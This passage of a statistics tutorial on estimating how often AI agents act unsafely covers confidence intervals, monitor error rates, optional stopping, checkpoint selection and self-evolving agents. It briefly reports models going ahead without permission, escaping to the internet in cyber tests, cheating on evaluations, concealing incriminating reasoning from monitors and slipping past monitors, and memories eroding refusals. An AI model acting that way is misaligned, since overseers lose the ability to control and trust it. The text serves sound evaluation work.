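GPT-6 Astra has the highest attack rate whether each model had 48 runs or 480. The strength of the evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is more dangerous than GPT-5.5 depends on the missing run count. With 48 runs each, Sol attacked three times and GPT-5.5 never did. If the two models had the same risk, all three attacks would come from the same model about a quarter of the time. With 480 runs each, the counts are 30 and zero, and chance is not a credible explanation for the difference.

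The system card's 499 runs can't be the denominator for the 29.2% figure, because no whole number of runs out of 499 rounds to 29.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 12.0% and 29.2%, even if the higher figure comes from only 48 runs. The two figures probably come from different sets of challenges or use different definitions of the event.

A percentage can also be ambiguous about which runs it covers. According to the system card, GPT-6 Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time and sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated replies. The 27% could be a share of all runs or only of the runs in which the model asked, in which case it went ahead in about 22% of all runs.

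Results of 0% and 100% also need denominators. In December 2026, AISI published a test on a better-defended range, in which the event was taking control of a protected part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for the two newer models: 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra after one run was cut short. The lower Wilson limits for these success rates are 76% and 74%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper limit would be 24% if it failed in all of 12 runs, but 56% if it failed in all of three.

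GPT-6 Astra's result also depends on counting only completed runs. If the interrupted run counted as a failure, the result would be 11 of 12, and the lower limit would drop to 65%. AISI had good reason to exclude that run, because an unrelated infrastructure fault ended it.

The denominator should contain only runs in which the event could have happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many from tests unrelated to hacking, and the total is now seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million gives a rate almost 3,000 times lower than dividing six by 141,000, mainly because the added runs offered little or no opportunity for such an attack.

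### False alarms and missed events

The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. People can't read thousands of transcripts of that length, so evaluators use language models as monitors to search for unsafe actions. Let s be the proportion of unsafe runs that a monitor flags, and f the proportion of safe runs that it flags by mistake. If the true risk is p, the proportion of all runs flagged is

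s p + f(1 − p).

Suppose the true risk p is 0.1%, and the monitor flags a share s = 90% of unsafe runs and f = 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 unsafe runs and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 8% of these 1,089 flags are correct, and the flagged rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true risk. The 95% Wilson interval for the flagged rate is 1.03% to 1.16%, and more runs would only narrow it around the wrong value.

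In principle, the evaluator can solve the equation for the true risk:

p = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f).

In the example this gives 0.1%, but the estimate is reliable only if f is known almost exactly. If the evaluator takes f to be 0.9%, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.21%, and at 1.1% it becomes negative. Estimating f to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 safe runs with hand-checked labels.

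It is usually easier to check the flagged runs and count only the confirmed ones. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. About one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts belonged to an incident. A reviewer that misclassified one harmless transcript in a thousand would have produced about 9,200 false positives alongside the seven real runs.

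OpenAI's monitor grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the system card, every level 4 flag so far has been either a false positive or an artificial case designed to test the monitor. An evaluator who counted those flags without reading the transcripts would report a nonzero rate for an event that nobody has confirmed.

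Checking the flags removes false alarms but does not recover the events that the monitor missed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a monitor to detect agents that broke the rules of a cyber test. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples that people had found. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The true miss rate may be higher than estimated, because people probably found the more obvious examples.

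A clean record is also weaker evidence if the monitor misses some unsafe runs. If the monitor catches a proportion s of unsafe runs and flags none of n runs, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. For example, if it catches half of unsafe runs and flags none of 1,000 runs, the limit is about 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

The events that monitors miss may be the most serious ones. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its first three incidents, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, which involved Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led these monitors to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

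Differences in s can also distort a comparison between models. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its coding agent Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. The monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns at level 3 or above and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These counts give rates per final turn, not per conversation, so they don't include anything the new model might have done earlier.

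OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra misbehaves about half as often depends on the monitor being equally good at catching both models. The monitor judges a model partly by its written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsafe turns and 40% of GPT-6 Astra's, and every flag were correct, the true counts would be about 91 and 85. To check for such a difference, people would have to read a very large random sample of unflagged turns from each model, because unsafe turns are so rare.

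## Testing until a clean batch appears: stopping and selection

AISI ended its July cyber test early because of what the agents had done, so the number of runs depended on the results. Doing the opposite, testing until the results look good, is more dangerous for a safety claim.

Suppose a contract requires 95% confidence that a policy's risk is below 5%. By the exact zero-event formula, 59 episodes without an unsafe event are enough. A policy with a risk of exactly 5% would produce a clean batch of that size with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, which is below the permitted 5%. With 58 episodes the probability would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high.

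Good policies often fail this test. A policy with a risk of 1%, a fifth of the limit, has at least one unsafe event in 45% of batches of 59 episodes. A team whose policy fails can therefore plausibly blame bad luck and ask for another try.

### Five chances to pass

If the team discards each failed batch and tries again, up to five times, a policy with a 5% risk passes with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0485)⁵ = 22%.

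With no cap on the number of tries, this policy is certain to pass eventually. A team that starts a new batch after every unsafe event needs about 392 episodes on average to get 59 clean ones in a row. The problem is worst for policies just above the limit. A policy with a 10% risk, by contrast, passes within five tries only 1% of the time.

The discarded batches are part of the evidence. Suppose the first batch has two unsafe episodes, the second four, and the third none. Together they have 6 unsafe episodes in 177, and the exact one-sided 95% upper limit is 6.6%, so the policy has not met the standard.

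The team's reason for stopping doesn't affect a Bayesian analysis, because the updated distribution depends only on the data. But the analysis has to include all the data. With a uniform prior, the probability that the risk is below 5% is 95% after the clean batch alone and 79% after all three batches.

A team may discard a batch for a reason unrelated to its results, such as a power cut, if the team wrote that exception into the test plan in advance. If the team changes the policy after a failure, the next batch tests a different policy. But if the changes don't affect the risk, the chance of passing within five tries is still 22%.

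To allow retries, the team can divide the permitted 5% error among the tries beforehand. With five tries at 1% each, every batch needs 90 clean episodes instead of 59. To leave the number of tries open, the team can allow 2.5% error on the first try, 1.25% on the second, and keep halving, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first batch then needs 72 clean episodes, the second 86 and the third 99, and each further batch needs about 14 more.

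### Looking at the results after every episode

A team can also go wrong without discarding anything. Suppose it keeps every episode, recalculates the exact one-sided upper limit after each one and stops as soon as the limit is below 5%. That can first happen at 59 episodes if there are no unsafe events, at 93 if there is one, and so on:

| Episodes so far | Unsafe episodes allowed | Chance that a policy with 5% risk meets this standard | Chance that it has passed by now |
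|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 11.7% |

Each row on its own is a valid test with at most 5% error. The team that watches the results can pass at any of the five rows, so by 181 episodes its error is more than twice the stated 5%. The error is lower than with five separate batches because each look includes the earlier episodes. It keeps growing as the test continues, and approaches 100% if there is no maximum number of episodes.

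Two-sided intervals have the same problem. If the true risk is 5% and an evaluator computes a Wilson interval after every episode, an unsafe event in any of the first three episodes, which has a 14% chance of happening, produces an interval entirely above 5%. The Wilson interval has roughly 95% coverage when the number of episodes is fixed in advance, but here the evaluator can stop when the result is most striking.

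In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe asked how fast this error grows. For binomial data they calculated the answer exactly. Take a fair coin and test after every toss, at the 5% level, whether it is fair. No result can reach that level before the sixth toss, when six heads or six tails have a combined probability of 3.1%. The ninth toss adds 2.3%, so the error after ten looks is 5.5%. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives these rates for longer sequences:

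| Number of looks | Yes-or-no data | Continuous, normally distributed data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

*Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) recreated the 1969 binomial table with 10,000 simulated sequences per entry. The simulation also gives an error rate of 22.7% for 100 looks and about 26% for 150. The rates for a rare unsafe event differ from those for a fair coin, but they grow with the number of looks for the same reason.

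### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A stopping rule can reduce an interval's coverage even if the rule doesn't involve a target risk. For example, a program might compute an interval after every episode and stop when the interval is narrow enough. With the Wald interval, this is the Chow–Robbins method. Its coverage approaches the stated level as the required width shrinks towards zero, but Budde and colleagues point out that coverage can be below that level at any particular width.

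Replacing the Wald interval with Clopper–Pearson does not solve the problem, even though Clopper–Pearson has guaranteed coverage when the number of episodes is fixed. The interval is narrowest when the observed rate is near 0 or 1, so the program tends to stop when the rate is extreme by chance. For example, suppose a 90% interval must be at most 10 percentage points wide. After 29 clean episodes, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0% to 9.8%, so the program stops. It would have continued if a few of those episodes had been unsafe. Budde and colleagues calculated this rule's coverage for a range of true probabilities and found that it sometimes fell below 90%.

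The shortfall in coverage can be large when the quantity being estimated is an average instead of a probability. Budde and colleagues ran the Chow–Robbins method at 95% confidence on 44 benchmark problems about average rewards. Coverage was significantly below 95% on 16 of them, and the lowest was 72%.

They found no such failure in a more elaborate method by Chen, but its soundness is still a conjecture, unproved for probabilities near one half and proved elsewhere only for a one-sided version. A method by Frey does guarantee coverage. It calculates beforehand how much stricter each look must be to keep the overall error within the limit, but this calculation becomes very hard at sample sizes between about 100 and 1,000.

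Ten of the statistical model checkers in the survey let users specify an interval width. Only two of those ten used a method with proven coverage, and both used the Hoeffding bound, which gives wide intervals.

Budde and colleagues recommend calculating the number of episodes in advance from the worst case, an observed rate of one half. For a 90% interval 10 percentage points wide, this takes 288 episodes with the continuity-corrected Wilson interval, 290 with Clopper–Pearson and 600 with the Hoeffding bound. Chen's method also needs more than 290 episodes for many true probabilities.

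Chen's method needs fewer episodes when the probability is close to 0 or 1, as it usually is in evaluations of unsafe events. Fixing the number at 290 then gives more precision than planned. With three unsafe episodes in 290, the 90% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.3% to 2.7%, a quarter of the planned width. To avoid running more episodes than necessary, an evaluator can use part of the permitted error to calculate a rough interval from a first batch, then calculate the number of remaining episodes from the worst case inside that interval.

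### A fixed test that tolerates some events

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of episodes once and read the result once. To make a low-risk policy less likely to fail by chance, the team with the 5% limit can run 181 episodes and allow up to four unsafe ones. A policy with a 5% risk still passes only 4.9% of the time, but a policy with a 1% risk passes 96% of the time, up from 55% with 59 episodes.

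The team may stop this test early, failing the policy at the fifth unsafe episode or passing it at the 177th safe one. The decision is the same as if all 181 episodes had run, so the error rate doesn't change. A policy with a 20% chance of an unsafe event per episode fails after 25 episodes on average. Medical researchers call this kind of early stopping curtailed sampling, and Kane and Zelterman (2015) derive how many trials it takes to reach either a set number of successes or a set number of failures.

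### Planned looks and error spending

Clinical trials often need to stop early for ethical reasons, so medical statisticians developed group-sequential designs, which allow a few planned looks at the data, each at a stricter significance level. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) simulated trials of two equally good treatments. With five looks at the 5% level, about 14% of the trials wrongly found a difference.

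Pocock's method uses the same stricter level at every look, which is 1.6% for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming method is extremely strict at first and relaxes later, with levels of 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.85%, 2.28% and 4.17% for five looks. Both keep the overall error at 5%, but Pocock's method needs a maximum sample about 20% larger to detect a real difference equally often. Without that increase, the chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to 72%. The O'Brien–Fleming method loses almost none of that chance but seldom stops a trial very early. In a breast-cancer trial that Skovlund reanalysed, Pocock's rule would have stopped the trial after four years and the O'Brien–Fleming rule after seven.

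Looking at the data more times requires a stricter significance level at each look. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives the example of ten looks, which require a level of 1.07% each. McPherson insisted that the trial protocol specify the number and timing of the looks.

An evaluator can apply Pocock's level for five equally spaced looks by computing a 98.4% Wilson interval (z = 2.41) at each look. For 86 unsafe episodes in 1,000, this interval is 6.7% to 11.0%, compared with 7.0% to 10.5% for a 95% interval. Pocock's levels rely on a normal approximation, so for rare events the evaluator should calculate the error rate from the binomial distribution.

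An error-spending plan does this by deciding beforehand how much of the 5% each look may use. For example, the team could plan two looks:

1. After 90 episodes, the policy passes if there have been no unsafe events. A policy with a 5% risk does this 0.99% of the time, which leaves about 4% for the second look.
2. Otherwise the team continues to 184 episodes and allows up to four unsafe ones in total. A policy with a 5% risk fails the first look and passes the second 3.98% of the time, so the total error is 4.97%.

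This test takes at most three more episodes than the fixed test. A policy with a 1% risk passes at the first look 40% of the time, and the test takes 146 episodes on average. The observed rate after an early pass is always zero, so it understates the risk and should not serve as the estimate.

### Stopping at a fixed number of events

In inverse binomial sampling, the evaluator chooses a number r in advance and runs episodes until the r-th unsafe event. The number of episodes N is then random, so the formulas for a fixed number of episodes no longer apply, and the simple proportion r/N can be badly biased. If the true risk is 5% and the evaluator always stops at the first unsafe event, the average of 1/N is 15.8%.

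For r of at least 2, an unbiased estimate is (r − 1)/(N − 1). The interval follows from the fact that N is greater than n exactly when the first n episodes contain fewer than r events. Applying the Clopper–Pearson reasoning to N gives:

- as lower limit, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for r events in N episodes;
- as upper limit, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for r − 1 events in N − 1 episodes.

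The upper limit uses one event fewer because the last episode had to be unsafe. If the tenth event occurs in episode 200, the estimate is 9/199, or 4.5%, and the 95% interval is 2.4% to 8.4%. If the number of episodes had been fixed at 200 in advance and ten were unsafe, the Clopper–Pearson interval would be 2.4% to 9.0%.

With ten events, the correction is modest. If AISI's alarm had come exactly at the tenth unsafe run, after 122 runs in total, the interval for that stopping rule would be 4.0% to 13.7%, close to the Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. The agents' use of each other's files is a more serious problem for that estimate.

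This design suits an evaluator who wants a set relative precision, since that depends on the number of events, but the test can run for a long time. Ten events take 200 episodes on average at a risk of 5%, but 100,000 at a risk of 1 in 10,000, and with a policy that never fails the test would never end. A practical plan therefore also needs a maximum number of episodes, and the interval has to account for both ways of stopping.

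### Evidence that remains valid at every look

Some methods let the evaluator check the results after every episode and stop at any time. The simplest keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each safe episode multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each unsafe episode multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Each factor is the probability of that result at a risk of 1% divided by its probability at a risk of 5%. The policy passes when the score reaches 20.

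If the true risk is 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. At higher risks the average factor is below 1, so the same limit applies. A policy with no unsafe events passes after 73 episodes, and each unsafe event adds 40 episodes.

This is half of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Budde and colleagues describe as an efficient way to test a threshold. The full test can also stop with a rejection. The 1% is a guess at the policy's risk. A poor guess doesn't raise the error rate, but it can make the test useless. With these factors, a policy whose risk is between 2.5% and 5% may never pass, even though it meets the 5% limit.

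| Test for a risk below 5% | Chance that a policy with 1% risk passes | Average number of episodes for that policy |
|---|---|---|
| 59 episodes, no events allowed | 55% | 59 |
| 181 episodes, up to four events allowed | 96% | 181 |
| Looks at 90 and 184 episodes | 96% | 146 |
| Running score, no maximum | 100% | 122 |

A confidence sequence extends the idea to intervals. It gives an interval after every episode, and all of them together contain the true value with probability at least 95%. Instead of betting on a risk of 1%, the evaluator averages over all risks from 0 to 1 with equal weight. After k unsafe episodes in n, the interval contains every p for which

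(n + 1) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) > 0.05.

The expression is the binomial probability of the observed count multiplied by n + 1. For 86 in 1,000, the interval is 5.7% to 12.2%, nearly twice as wide as the Wilson interval. To match the Wilson interval's width, the evaluator would need about 3,900 episodes. Showing a risk below 5% takes 158 clean episodes instead of 59. That is a lot of extra testing if the evaluator only intends to check the results once or twice, but the interval stays valid if someone later decides to extend the test.

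Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, applies confidence sequences to a harder problem, estimating one policy's performance from data collected by another. In a simple grid game, the ordinary interval missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the probability that the confidence sequence had missed it at any point stayed within the permitted error. Those sequences are asymptotic, so their guarantee is approximate and needs large samples. For yes-or-no scores from the frozen policy itself, the guarantee of the formula above holds without approximation from the first episode.

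### Choosing among 20 checkpoints

Training produces many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and a team usually tests several before choosing one. This gives the team several chances at a clean batch, even if it never repeats a test or stops one early. Suppose it tests 20 checkpoints once each on 59 episodes, and each checkpoint has a 5% risk of an unsafe event per episode. Each batch then has a 4.85% chance of being clean. If the batches are independent, the probability that at least one is clean is 1 − (1 − 0.0485)²⁰, or 63%.

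The selected checkpoint's estimate is also too low. If each of the 20 checkpoints runs 100 episodes, the lowest count of unsafe episodes averages 1.4, although the expected count for every checkpoint is 5.

Many teams run all checkpoints from the same starting scenes to make comparisons fairer. The batches are then not independent, and the chance of at least one clean batch could be anywhere from 4.85% to 97%. The Bonferroni method still works. Dividing 5% by 20 gives 0.25% per checkpoint, so each needs 117 clean episodes. This requirement grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, and with 250,000 of them each would need 301.

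Running every candidate that many times is wasteful when the team will use only one. The team can instead choose a checkpoint first and then test it on fresh episodes. Once the choice is final, the new episodes are independent of it, so 59 clean ones are enough however many candidates there were. For 20 checkpoints, a first round of 59 episodes each and a fresh batch of 59 take 1,239 episodes, compared with 2,340 for the Bonferroni plan.

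### A validation batch of 602,267 episodes

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) builds this step into a training method. The method searches for a policy that earns a high reward while keeping the probability of an unsafe episode below a set limit. In the test problem, an agent passes through eight states and chooses a safe or risky action in each. An episode is unsafe if the agent reaches a bad state by step 13, and the limit on that probability is 13%.

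Training consisted of 250,000 updates, each producing a new policy. Lu and Yi then picked one of these policies at random and ran it for 602,267 fresh episodes. The observed unsafe rate was 12.62%. Adding a margin of 0.175 percentage points gave an upper limit of 12.79%, below 13%, so they accepted the policy. Because the problem is artificial, they could calculate the policy's true risk, which was 12.60%.

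The proof conditions on all the training data, which fixes the selected policy, so the validation episodes are IID and the count of unsafe ones is binomial. This holds however complicated the training was and however many policies it went through. The number of episodes is large because the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A 95% Wilson interval with the same margin would need about 140,000 episodes.

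If the upper limit exceeds the permitted risk, the method returns "unresolved" instead of a policy. The risk may be too high, or the batch may have been unlucky. A team that then validates another candidate is testing repeatedly, even if it uses fresh episodes each time, so it has to divide its permitted error among the tests. If it uses the old validation episodes to pick the next candidate, those episodes become training data and can't validate the result.

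### One sample for every candidate

Lu and Yi's other method certifies many policies from one sample without correcting for the number of policies. It draws next states for every state-action pair and builds a confidence set for each pair's transition probabilities. For any policy, it then works backwards from the horizon, as in the recursion for the three-state chain, using the most dangerous transition probabilities in the set at each step. If all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, the resulting upper limit holds for every policy at once, including one the team chooses after seeing the data.

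The test problem has 256 policies that always take the same action in the same state. With 1,000 draws for each of the 16 unknown combinations, the method certified none of them. With 2,000 it returned a policy in 30 of 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more in every trial. All the policies it returned met the 13% limit. In a larger test with 145 rules for operating a battery on an electricity grid, the method needed 1,500 draws for each of 880 combinations, or 1.3 million in all, to return a policy in 59 of 60 trials.

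The method requires a known list of states, a way to sample any transition at will and a known cap on how many states can follow each action. A small simulator can provide all three. An evaluator of a language-model agent usually has only whole episodes, and so must either apply a Bonferroni correction or run fresh episodes of the selected policy.

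## Agents that change between episodes

A count of unsafe episodes estimates the risk of one policy only if the policy stays the same throughout. Suppose an agent's risk is 1% per episode for 500 episodes, then an update raises it to 10% for the next 500. An evaluator who pools the thousand episodes will count about 5 + 50 = 55 unsafe ones. The 95% Wilson interval for 55 in 1,000 is 4.2% to 7.1%, which excludes both the old risk and the current one.

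The interval does contain the average risk over the thousand episodes, 5.5%, but it is slightly too wide for that average, as was the interval for the pooled models in the cyber tests. If the team fixed the date of the update in advance, the evaluator can split the batch at that date. Five unsafe episodes in 500 give an interval of 0.4% to 2.3% for the old version, and 50 in 500 give 7.7% to 12.9% for the current one. Splitting doesn't help when the agent changes after every episode, because each version has only one episode. It is also unreliable when the results trigger the changes.

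### A patch after the first unsafe event

Suppose a team runs 100 episodes of a policy that has a 15% chance of an unsafe event in each episode. The team patches the policy after the first unsafe event, and the patch removes the risk completely. The team will almost certainly count 1 unsafe event, whereas without the patch it would count 15 on average. The Wilson interval for 1 in 100 is 0.2% to 5.4%, which contains neither the original risk of 15% nor the current risk of 0%.

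"The agent's risk" could now mean three things:

| Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| What was the average risk over the 100 episodes run? | 0.15% times the number of episodes up to the first unsafe event |
| What is the risk of the policy as it now stands? | 0% |
| What does the whole process of testing and patching produce? | One unsafe episode per 100, or 1% on average |

The answer to the first question depends on when the unsafe event happens, which is random. The average risk is 0.15% if the event happens in episode 1 and 3% if it happens in episode 20, but the count is 1 either way. The lower Wilson limit is 0.18%, so the interval misses the average risk whenever the first episode is unsafe, and its coverage is about 85%.

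Optional stopping reduces coverage in the same way. Once the patch has removed the risk, further episodes add nothing to the count or to the total risk, so the error in the count stays the same. A team that patches when the results look bad will therefore tend to end up with counts that are too high.

### Memory that carries over

Some agents change without a patch because they store notes from each episode and consult them in later ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) write the change as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where θ is the agent's components (its model, memory, tools and workflow) before an episode, τ is the record of the episode, r is the feedback, and θ′ is the components afterwards. Each episode's risk can then depend on the results of all earlier episodes.

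In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and stored the strategies it had used. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% before these tasks to 54.4% with the stored strategies in its prompt, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect when the memories came only from harmless tasks and the model's weights never changed. On a set of harmful web requests, the attack success rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. The whole-number percentages suggest that the set had about 100 requests, so Claude's six-point rise, considered alone, could be due to chance. But the rate rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks.

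Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with these instructions and 51% with the memories it had built up during use, so longer prompts don't explain the rise. The researchers attribute it to the content of the memories, which is mostly about how to complete tasks and seldom about when to refuse. If a deployed agent keeps its memories, an evaluator who clears them before every episode would therefore measure a lower risk than users face.

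### The average risk over the episodes run

We can still compute an interval for the average risk when the agent changes in response to results. Let X_i be 1 if episode i is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the probability that it is unsafe given everything that happened before it. Given that history, X_i − p_i has an expected value of zero. The sum of these differences over the first n episodes, M_n, is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given its history, is its current value.

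The bound on this total takes three steps:

1. Each gap has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's lemma then states that for any λ > 0, the average of e^(λ(X_i − p_i)) is at most e^(λ²/8), whatever the past.
2. Because this holds after every possible past, the factors can be multiplied episode by episode. The average of e^(λM_n) is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8).
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that M_n reaches nε is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). The best choice of λ is 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²).

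The same argument works in the other direction. Write p̂ for the observed rate and p̄ for the average of the p_i. Then

P( |p̂ − p̄| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

This is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, and it gives the same width as Hoeffding's inequality for independent episodes. For 55 unsafe episodes in 1,000, the 95% interval is 1.2% to 9.8%, three times as wide as the Wilson interval. Published versions differ in their constants, and the one in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) would give an interval four times as wide as this one. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) proves a one-sided version that, when rescaled, has the sharper constant and also holds at every later episode count.

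The bound requires each p_i to depend only on what happened before episode i. Between episodes, the evaluator may change the agent, the task or the starting state for any reason, including the results so far. But the evaluator cannot decide whether an episode counts after seeing how it ended. Agents that run at the same time and exchange messages are also a problem, because their episodes have no clear order.

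For a clean record the bound is very loose, with a one-sided limit of 3.9% after 1,000 episodes. A better limit comes from a running score that starts at 1, is multiplied by 1/(1 − p_i) after each safe episode and drops to zero at the first unsafe one. Its average is always 1, so by Markov's inequality it is 20 or more after n episodes with probability at most 5%. After n clean episodes, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that

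(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n) > 0.05,

which keeps the average risk below about 3/n. The rule of three thus still works for an agent that changes, as long as the claim is about the average. It reveals very little about the latest version. The product would still be above 0.05 if the first 999 episodes had carried no risk and the last one a risk of 94%.

### The risk of the latest version

To estimate the current risk, the evaluator freezes the latest version of the agent, including its memory, and runs new episodes, each starting from that frozen copy. The Wilson interval then applies, as it does to fresh episodes of a checkpoint chosen after training.

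Zhao and colleagues measured safety in this way after every 20 steps of memory-building. In a household simulation, the attack success rate rose early and stayed high. Shao and colleagues ran one agent through 100 rounds of simulated customer service and tested it on ten queries after every tenth round. Ten queries are enough to detect only large changes, since 3 unsafe answers in 10 give an interval of 11% to 60%.

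Each estimate applies only until the next update. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) consider a system that its operator can't freeze and estimate its average error rate over a window of recent cases. They draw cases from the window uniformly at random, have people label them, and compute an upper limit on that rate that holds at every time step. The limit is valid however the error rate changed within the window, because the randomness comes from the sampling. It would not be valid if people labelled only the cases that looked suspicious.

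However, a window's average risk lags behind changes in the agent. A hundred episodes after the update raises the risk from 1% to 10%, a window of 500 episodes still contains 400 from before the update, and its average risk is 2.8%. A shorter window catches up faster but has fewer cases to sample.

### The campaign as the episode

An operator who will deploy a learning agent at many sites needs to know what the learning process does on average. The operator can't find this out from one long run, because chance events early in the run may affect everything that follows. Shao and colleagues give the example of a service agent that learns to associate refunds with good feedback and starts offering refunds that nobody requested. Another copy with different early customers might never learn that association.

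*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies bandit algorithms, which shift their choices towards actions that have produced higher rewards. The total reward varies from one deployment to another, even with the same population. Intervals that treat the rounds of one deployment as independent can contain the algorithm's expected reward far less often than their stated confidence level. Praharaj and colleagues note that standard methods work if the evaluator can run the algorithm several times independently and treats each whole run as one observation.

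When an agent changes between episodes, the evaluator counts a whole campaign of episodes as a single trial. Every campaign starts from the same initial version of the agent with empty memory, draws its own tasks and keeps all its updates until it ends. The evaluator must also define an unsafe campaign, for example as one with at least one unsafe episode in 50. If 6 of 20 campaigns are unsafe, the 95% Wilson interval for the probability of an unsafe campaign is 14.5% to 51.9%.

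The evaluator needs 59 campaigns with no unsafe event to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of campaigns are unsafe, whether each campaign lasts ten episodes or a thousand. To estimate the average risk per episode instead, the evaluator calculates the fraction of unsafe episodes in each campaign and uses the variation between those fractions to get the standard error, as with shared tasks.

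Praharaj and colleagues offer a method for bandits that needs data from only one deployment. They use the data to fit a simulator of the rewards, run the algorithm thousands of times in it, and widen the resulting interval to allow for errors in the simulator. In their tests, these intervals had reliable coverage where standard methods often had too little. But the method applies only to problems with a fixed list of actions, each with its own reward distribution. An agent that browses the web would need a far more complicated simulator.

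### Starting states chosen by red-teamers

Even when the agent stays frozen, testers may choose starting states based on earlier results. In red-teaming, they search for situations that make an agent misbehave and usually follow up on whatever has worked. The proportion of unsafe attempts then estimates how often the search succeeds rather than p(H), which depends on how often each starting state occurs in use.

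Importance weights can correct for the search if the evaluator knows the sampling probabilities. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting state s in use, r(s) the risk from that state, and q_i(s) the probability with which the search picks it for episode i. Each unsafe episode counts as μ(s)/q_i(s) instead of 1. The expected score is then

Σ q_i(s) r(s) μ(s)/q_i(s) = Σ μ(s) r(s) = p(H).

The q_i may depend on earlier results, provided that the evaluator knows the value of q_i for each draw. Each q_i must also be positive wherever unsafe events can occur in deployment, or the sum leaves out part of the risk.

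For example, suppose 1% of starts in use are difficult and carry a 30% risk, and the other 99% carry a risk of 0.1%. Then p(H) is 0.40%. For 1,000 episodes, the search affects the results as follows:

| Share of difficult starts in the test | Yield | Average weighted estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in use | 0.4% | 0.40% | 0.20 points |
| 50% | 15% | 0.40% | 0.14 points |
| 90% | 27% | 0.40% | 0.31 points |
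| 100% | 30% | 0.30% | 0.01 points |

A moderate focus on difficult starts makes the estimate more precise. If the focus is too strong, each rare failure from an ordinary start gets a weight of 9.9 and can more than triple the estimate. A test with only difficult starts misses a quarter of the risk, and its tiny standard error doesn't reflect the missing risk. The Wilson interval doesn't apply to the weighted scores because they aren't yes-or-no outcomes.

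Human testers can't state the probability with which they would have written a particular prompt, so their results can't be reweighted to estimate p(H). One confirmed failure still proves that p(H) is above zero if that starting state can occur in use. To estimate p(H), the evaluator needs new episodes from the intended starting distribution.

### An admission test for learning robots

A robot that keeps learning needs a test for every update, and each test may let a bad update through. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, divide the permitted error δ among the updates. The share for update number t is

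α_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares never add up to more than δ. With δ = 5%, the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the eighth 0.05%.

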